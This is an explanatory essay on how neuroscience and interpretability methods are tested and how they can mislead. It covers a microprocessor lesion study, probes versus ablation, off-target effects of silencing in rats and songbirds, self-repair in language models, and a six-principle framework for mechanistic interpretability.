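|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 8, 4, 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 2 | 0, 4, 8 | 12 |

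Counting spikes alone would not distinguish these events, but someone who knew the two kernels could recover both numbers from the spike timing. Tsuda had raised this possibility in his reply to Robinson.

Ba and colleagues report that DUNL separated salience from value in dopamine neurons. It also detected several events at once in neurons of the thalamus while an experimenter moved an animal's whiskers, and identified different kinds of response to irregular puffs of odour in the olfactory cortex. Because DUNL works on single trials, it does not need the averaging over many repeats that tuning curves require, which helps when an animal behaves freely and the same situation never occurs twice.

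DUNL shares some limits with an SAE. Someone still has to decide what each kernel means, and Ba and colleagues ask whether the components such methods extract are the true ones. In the dopamine experiments, the researchers could compare the components with rewards whose size and timing they had chosen. They have no such record when an animal explores on its own, which is when they most need the method.

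## How can one tell whether a reading of a code is right?

When researchers have no independent record of what a signal means, one way to check their reading of a code is to try the same methods on a system they already understand and see whether they get the known answer.

### A computer chip as the test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose workings were already understood. Another team had photographed its circuits and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so a simulator could calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

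Engineers understand the chip as a hierarchy. The chip reads an instruction, such as "add register A to register B". A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right parts, an arithmetic unit adds the numbers, and the result goes into a register or out to memory. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders contain logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would produce anything like this description.

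The chip's "behaviours" were three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each, which covered only its start-up. They then "lesioned" the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
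| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, though an experimenter might take some of the 186 for "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose two games share a circuit that adds two binary digits. It should produce a carry of 1 for 1 + 1 and a carry of 0 for every other sum, but a transistor that is stuck on makes the carry 1 every time. The first game still runs normally if it only adds 1 and 1 while starting up, but the second gets the wrong answer and may crash if it adds 1 and 0. The transistor then looks specific to the second game, although both games use the adder.

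The 1,565 harmless lesions are also hard to interpret. Some of those transistors may do nothing important until after the first frame, and others may already have been on whenever their state mattered.

Jonas and Kording then measured tuning by counting each switch from off to on as a spike and plotting a transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five they plotted directly helped set the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. If a game draws a dark sky first and bright ground later, any transistor that switches on more often during the first stage will appear tuned to dark pixels.

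The average activity of neighbouring transistors looked surprisingly like brain data, with rhythms that differed from region to region, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which counts one region as influencing another if adding the first region's past activity improves a prediction based on the second region's own past. This correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

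Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components and compared these with 25 signals of known purpose. One component closely followed the clock that keeps the chip's steps in time, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

The chip could not run without these signals. But knowing that it has a clock and sometimes writes to memory doesn't explain how it adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording could also name the components only because they already had the list of signals. They chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and six components and 25 signals allow 150 comparisons, so some matches could be due to chance.

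### Was the chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some listeners said they had had the same idea years earlier, while others thought he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, whose shading network is described above, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading." Brains vary from one moment to the next, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip does none of this, and its programs are separate from its hardware. Sejnowski therefore saw no reason to expect methods for studying one to work on the other.

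Jonas and Kording accepted that generalising from a chip to a brain requires care, but argued that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, no randomness and only a few thousand parts, all of which an experimenter can manipulate. There is therefore little reason to expect a method that fails on the chip to succeed on a brain.

This reply is good for differences that only add difficulty, such as randomness, but weaker for methods that depend on something brains have and the chip lacks. The population vector, for example, works because many cells in motor cortex carry overlapping information about a reach, so losing one of 224 cells hardly matters. A chip designer has little reason to give hundreds of transistors almost the same job.

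Another objection is that starting up three games is too narrow a set of behaviours. Jonas and Kording agreed that the lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation. But they pointed out that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one brain function.

They also left out stimulation, an important kind of experiment. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* compares their lesions with work on young zebrafish by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues, who destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity was related to swimming. The effects varied a great deal, and after one lesion the fish swam more often. Vladimirov's team also stimulated small groups of neurons and watched which others responded.

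On the chip, an experimenter could stimulate a few transistors in the same way and work out what each logic gate does, then move on to larger circuits such as adders. As Benster points out, this approach depends on knowing where one module ends and the next begins, which is clear on a chip but not in a brain. Jonas and Kording thought an experimenter might be able to find an adder if they suspected the chip had one, understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to a small region.

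The study is therefore strong evidence that these methods can produce brain-like results that reveal little about how a system works, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in brains. Jonas and Kording had no score for success either, so they relied on their judgement that the results fell well short of what an engineer knows.

### Testing the methods on artificial networks

Artificial networks are closer to brains than a chip is, because they learn their tasks and their units, like neurons, combine many weighted inputs. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed trying each common method on many networks with different designs and tasks. She preferred trained networks when nobody knows in advance how they solve their tasks. Researchers who already know the answer may let it guide their analysis and then credit the method.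 People who construct test data also tend to build in the kind of simple mechanism they expect to find.

Without a known answer, the investigator has to use the method's result to predict what a new experiment will show. Lindsay grades the outcomes in four steps:

- the analysis gives nothing that anyone can interpret;
- it gives an intuition too vague to test;
- it suggests a specific experiment;
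- the experiment comes out as predicted.

Lindsay gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. Suppose an analysis separates the activity in one layer into components for the digit and components for the noise. If the separation is right, removing the noise components should make the network more accurate. If accuracy falls, the analysis was convincing but wrong. She also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and report every result, because otherwise people hear mainly about the analyses that worked.

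This was a plan, with no test results. Lindsay and David Bau argued for such a test again in a 2023 article. Its abstract, which appears in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, calls the test "much-needed".

Some tests of this kind exist. Lindsay cites a 2019 study in which Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared recurrent networks, whose units feed back to one another. The distances between activity patterns partly reflected features of the networks unrelated to their function. Certain aspects of how the activity changed over time were a more consistent guide to the computation.

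*System Identification of Neural Systems* tests the common practice of scoring artificial networks by how well they match brain recordings. The researchers replaced the recordings with activity from artificial networks whose design they knew. If the scoring works, the candidate with the same design as the network that produced the activity should score highest. The standard methods were "quite variable" at identifying the right candidate. A high score against real neurons is therefore weak evidence that the brain shares the network's design.

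Two experiments described earlier, by Lampinen and colleagues and by Gerasimov and colleagues, also had a known answer, because the researchers chose the features themselves. Both showed the conditions under which a method fails. Knowing these conditions is more useful than a general verdict on the method, because a researcher can check whether they hold in a new network.

A prediction can come true for the wrong reason, as when successful edits to facts in a language model seemed to confirm the results of causal tracing. This is a weakness of Lindsay's standard of a successful prediction, and tests with a known answer avoid it.

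### Information that is present but not used

Decoding is the clearest case of a method that can succeed without revealing what a network does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite examples from both brains and artificial networks. Researchers can decode the category of a picture from activity across much of the human visual system, but Grootswagers and colleagues found in 2018 that only some of this activity predicted how people categorised the pictures.

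Comparing activity with behaviour can help rule out wrong readings. If people use the patterns in one brain area to tell animals from tools, they should find it harder to categorise pictures that produce ambiguous patterns there. If they don't find those pictures harder, they probably aren't using that area's information about category for the task. Finding that they do is less conclusive, because a blurred picture could make both the decoding and the person's decision harder without one causing the other.

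Language models show the same gap between the information they encode and the information they use. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that models can encode properties of language that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that how accurately a probe reads a property doesn't reliably indicate how much that property matters for the model's behaviour.

A more direct test is to remove the information and see what changes. If a property lies along a direction d of length 1, one can subtract the part of the activity pattern x that points that way:

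x′ = x − (x · d)d.

Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and the pattern x is (5, 0). Then x · d is 3, and subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4). A readout along d now gives 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0, so the property is gone from that direction. But the first unit has also fallen from 5 to 3.2. If later units use the first unit for something else, the network may do worse even though it never used the property. Performance may also stay the same even though the network does use the property, because it has a second copy in another direction.

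### Probes and ablation choose different units

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared the units that are good for decoding with the units a network needs. They used four image networks and tested AlexNet most thoroughly, with 2,500 photographs from 50 classes.

For each class and layer, they measured every unit's selectivity and magnitude. Selectivity was the difference between the unit's average activity for pictures of the class and for other pictures. Magnitude was its average activity overall. They sorted the units by these two numbers into 16 groups of equal size. Then they fitted a probe to each group, silenced each group in turn, and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

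Probes worked best on units that strongly preferred the class and on units that strongly preferred everything else, because a unit that goes quiet for bookcases is as informative about them as one that becomes active. But silencing the group that was both the most selective and the most active usually had a far larger effect than silencing its neighbours. When Hayne and colleagues silenced this group in one layer of AlexNet, the correct answer for bookcases fell almost 300 places in the network's ranking. Silencing many of the other groups had little effect, even though probes on them were accurate. This pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in the other two networks more groups mattered.

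Selectivity alone is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a network's performance depends on a unit, as the earlier ablation studies suggested. But the method of silencing may account for some of the apparent importance of highly active units. Here are two imaginary units with the same selectivity.

| Unit | Activity for bookcases | Activity for other pictures | Change for a bookcase if silenced | Change if held at its average |
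|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | −10 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Each unit's average is halfway between its two activities. Holding a unit at its average removes the information it carries about bookcases and, if the two units have the same outgoing weights, disturbs both units' targets equally. Silencing the units disturbs unit A's targets five times as much as unit B's, although unit A distinguishes bookcases no better. Hayne and colleagues mention a different limit, that they measured changes only at the network's output and not in the layers between.

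### Silencing can exaggerate what a part does

An experimenter who silences part of a brain and sees a behaviour fail can conclude that the behaviour depended on that part at that moment. The failure does not establish that the part produces the behaviour, as Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*.

The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Five rats became much worse at the task when the researchers injected their motor cortex with a drug that temporarily silences neurons. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still do the task when tested five to ten days later. The group found this discrepancy by chance, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Ölveczky accidentally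 damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely to see what would happen. Ten days after its lesion, a rat that had failed under the drug performed normally.

Zebra finches offered a better chance to find the cause, because neuroscientists know their song circuit well. An area called Nif sends signals to HVC, an area thought to generate the timing of the song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif in five birds, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babble of young birds. In five other birds, they destroyed Nif. These birds did not sing until two days after surgery, and their songs were then much the same as before it, so they could not have relearned the song by practising.

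To see what happened during those two days, the group recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side of the brain with an electric current. The birds were able to sing within hours. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, activity in HVC fell sharply, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was back to normal by the third.

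A simple version of the group's model shows how this could happen. Suppose HVC is a chain of cells that fire one after another, and each cell fires if its input reaches 10. Each cell gets 8 from the cell before it and 3 from Nif. Without Nif, the input is only 8 and the song stops, even though the chain still stores the song's order. If the cells then become more excitable and their threshold drifts down to 7, the song returns without Nif.

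Otchy and colleagues call such an area *permissive*, meaning that a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it. An *instructive* area supplies information or a computation that the rest of the circuit lacks. An area can be permissive for one function and instructive for another. Rats need motor cortex to learn the lever task, and Nif helps young birds learn songs by imitation.

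The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who was not involved in the study, told The Scientist in *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that such effects at a distance could have been suspected, but nobody had shown them so explicitly. They probably depend on how strong the disturbance is and how long it lasts. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used 200-millisecond flashes of light to stimulate Nif's fibres inside HVC. This changed HVC activity in anaesthetised birds but did not disrupt song in the four birds tested while singing.

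### Lesions can hide what a part does

Permanent lesions have the opposite problem, because if two parts can each do a job, destroying one may have no lasting effect. *Methods matter* reports that animals that lose either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, have only brief trouble making their eyes jump to a target, while those that lose both have lasting trouble. Someone who destroyed only one at a time could conclude that neither was important.

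The recovery of a behaviour also doesn't mean that the circuit has gone back to working as it did. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes an experiment in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to their original form, but some measures of HVC activity remained abnormal. A circuit's state after recovery is therefore an unreliable guide to how it worked before.

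Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that after researchers remove some of a language model's attention heads, later parts of the model partly make up for the loss within the same run. The amount of this *self-repair* varies between inputs. The model's weights don't change during such a test, so the later parts can only be reacting to the altered activity they receive.

Suppose one attention head adds 6 to the score of the correct word and a later head normally adds 1. If removing the first head causes the later one to add 4, the total falls from 7 to 4, a loss of only half what the first head contributed. In an artificial network, the experimenter can also hold the later head at 1 while removing the first, and the total then falls by the full 6. Both results are correct, but the loss of 3 measures how much the network as a whole depends on the first head, while the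 loss of 6 measures what that head itself adds.

### Using several lesions to separate explanations

Silencing can teach us more if we choose a set of experiments for which rival explanations predict different results. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied an area of the mouse brain that becomes active before a movement. The mice had to wait before responding, and activity on both sides of the brain predicted their response. The two sides could hold the plan during the delay in at least three ways.

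| How the brain holds the plan | After briefly silencing one side | After briefly silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side works alone | The silenced side does not recover the plan | Neither side recovers it |
| Each side has a copy and can restore the other's | The silenced side recovers the plan | Neither side recovers it |
| Each side needs the other to keep the plan | Both sides lose the plan | Neither side recovers it |

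After Li and colleagues silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but after they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. These results fit the second row of the table. The one-sided experiment distinguishes between the three explanations, and the two-sided experiment makes it less likely that a third area had restored the plan.

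The songbird results warrant some caution, since silencing both sides could have disturbed a third area that would otherwise have helped. Still, the two experiments together show more than either could alone, because a single silencing experiment would have shown only whether the area mattered.

### Six questions about a mechanism

Hu and colleagues use cases like these to propose a general procedure for *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. They state six principles, numbered from 0 to 5, which amount to six questions:

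0. How much does the result depend on the way the researchers measured it?
1. What kind of thing explains the behaviour: a single unit, a feature, a circuit, a population or a path through time?
2. Does the network use the information, or is it only present?
3. What operation does the part perform, beyond making a difference?
4. How do the parts and their operations depend on one another?
5. What stays the same across training runs, tasks or sizes of network?

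The first question applies to all the others. For example, researchers often copy activity from one run of a network into another to find which parts matter, as Meng and colleagues did with a fact about the Eiffel Tower. The results can depend on how the researchers corrupt the input and how they measure the output.

Under Principle 1, researchers should not assume that the explanation lies at whatever level their method examines. If a researcher finds a selective unit, Hu and colleagues suggest checking whether the rest of the population can perform the task without it. If the researcher finds a pattern across the population, a few units might still be enough to explain it.

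Most ablation studies fall short of the third principle, as the chip illustrates. Forcing a transistor on showed that some games needed it. To show that the transistor belongs to an adder, an investigator would have to set the circuit's two inputs to each of their four combinations and check the sum and the carry. If the circuit is an adder, fixing the carry at 1 should leave 1 + 1 correct and make the other three sums wrong. That result would also count against the explanation that the circuit only detects whether its inputs differ, because such a circuit has no carry.

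Answers to the last question can make a researcher revisit the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's procedure stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the parts that carried it out changed. In such a case, listing particular attention heads would explain the circuit at the wrong level. However, consistency doesn't prove that a reading is right, as the "blue square" latents illustrated.

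No single study has to answer all six questions, and researchers can take them in any order. This makes the scheme useful for working out how much an experiment has established. For example, Grootswagers and colleagues addressed the second principle, and Li and colleagues addressed the fourth. Hu and colleagues support the scheme with selected examples but do not test whether researchers who follow it reach better explanations. They also set no threshold for how much evidence is enough.

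The scheme starts from a behaviour that someone wants to explain, which can be hard to choose and define. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies Marr's three levels to artificial networks and argues that researchers have concentrated on the physical parts and paid less attention to what the system computes and why. In the paper's example, researchers looking for a deception circuit in a language model would first need to define what counts as lying for such a system and what the behaviour achieves. Otherwise they could find a circuit that reliably affects false statements without knowing whether it is involved in deception.

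### What full access makes possible

Researchers can carry out many of these tests much more thoroughly on an artificial network than on a brain.

| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A sample of cells, or averages over many | Every unit, for any input |
| Connections | Complete maps only for small brains or pieces of tissue | The exact value of every weight |
| Repeating a trial | The brain's state differs each time | The same input can give exactly the same activity |
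| Interference | Often spreads and may do lasting damage | Can target any unit, direction or weight, and is easy to undo |
| Learning history | Hard to control | Researchers can retrain from the start with one change |

As Lindsay notes, this is more than experimenters can do even with the simplest animals. A neuroscientist who can't explain a result may suspect an input from an unrecorded area or a change in the animal's alertness. Someone studying an artificial network has all the data, so any gaps in the explanation are probably due to the method of analysis.

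Artificial networks can also test explanations of animal behaviour, such as the claim that attention improves an animal's performance by making certain cells respond more strongly. *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) proposes making the same neural change in a network that performs a similar task and checking whether its behaviour changes in the same way. A match shows that the neural change could be enough to produce the behaviour, but not that it does so in the animal, which may differ from the network in a relevant way.

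Some methods from neuroscience are hard to test in this way. Most artificial networks have no random variation from trial to trial, so a researcher studying how neurons share such variation has to decide how to add it, and the results may depend on that decision. Methods that study rhythms in electrical activity have a similar problem.

Full access also makes more experiments possible than anyone could run. Jonas and Kording could silence each transistor on the chip individually, but testing every pair would have taken more than six million lesions, and every group of three more than seven billion. If networks often have parts that can replace one another, as the eye-movement system does, single lesions will miss them. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis to choose which combinations to test.

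Even complete data does not settle what would count as understanding. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding often feels the same as the pleasure of misunderstanding. She thinks it should be possible to describe how a trained network works more briefly than by listing all its weights and activities, and that the same is true of a brain. But she accepts that simple explanations may be largely out of reach, and thinks neuroscientists would need to take that result seriously.
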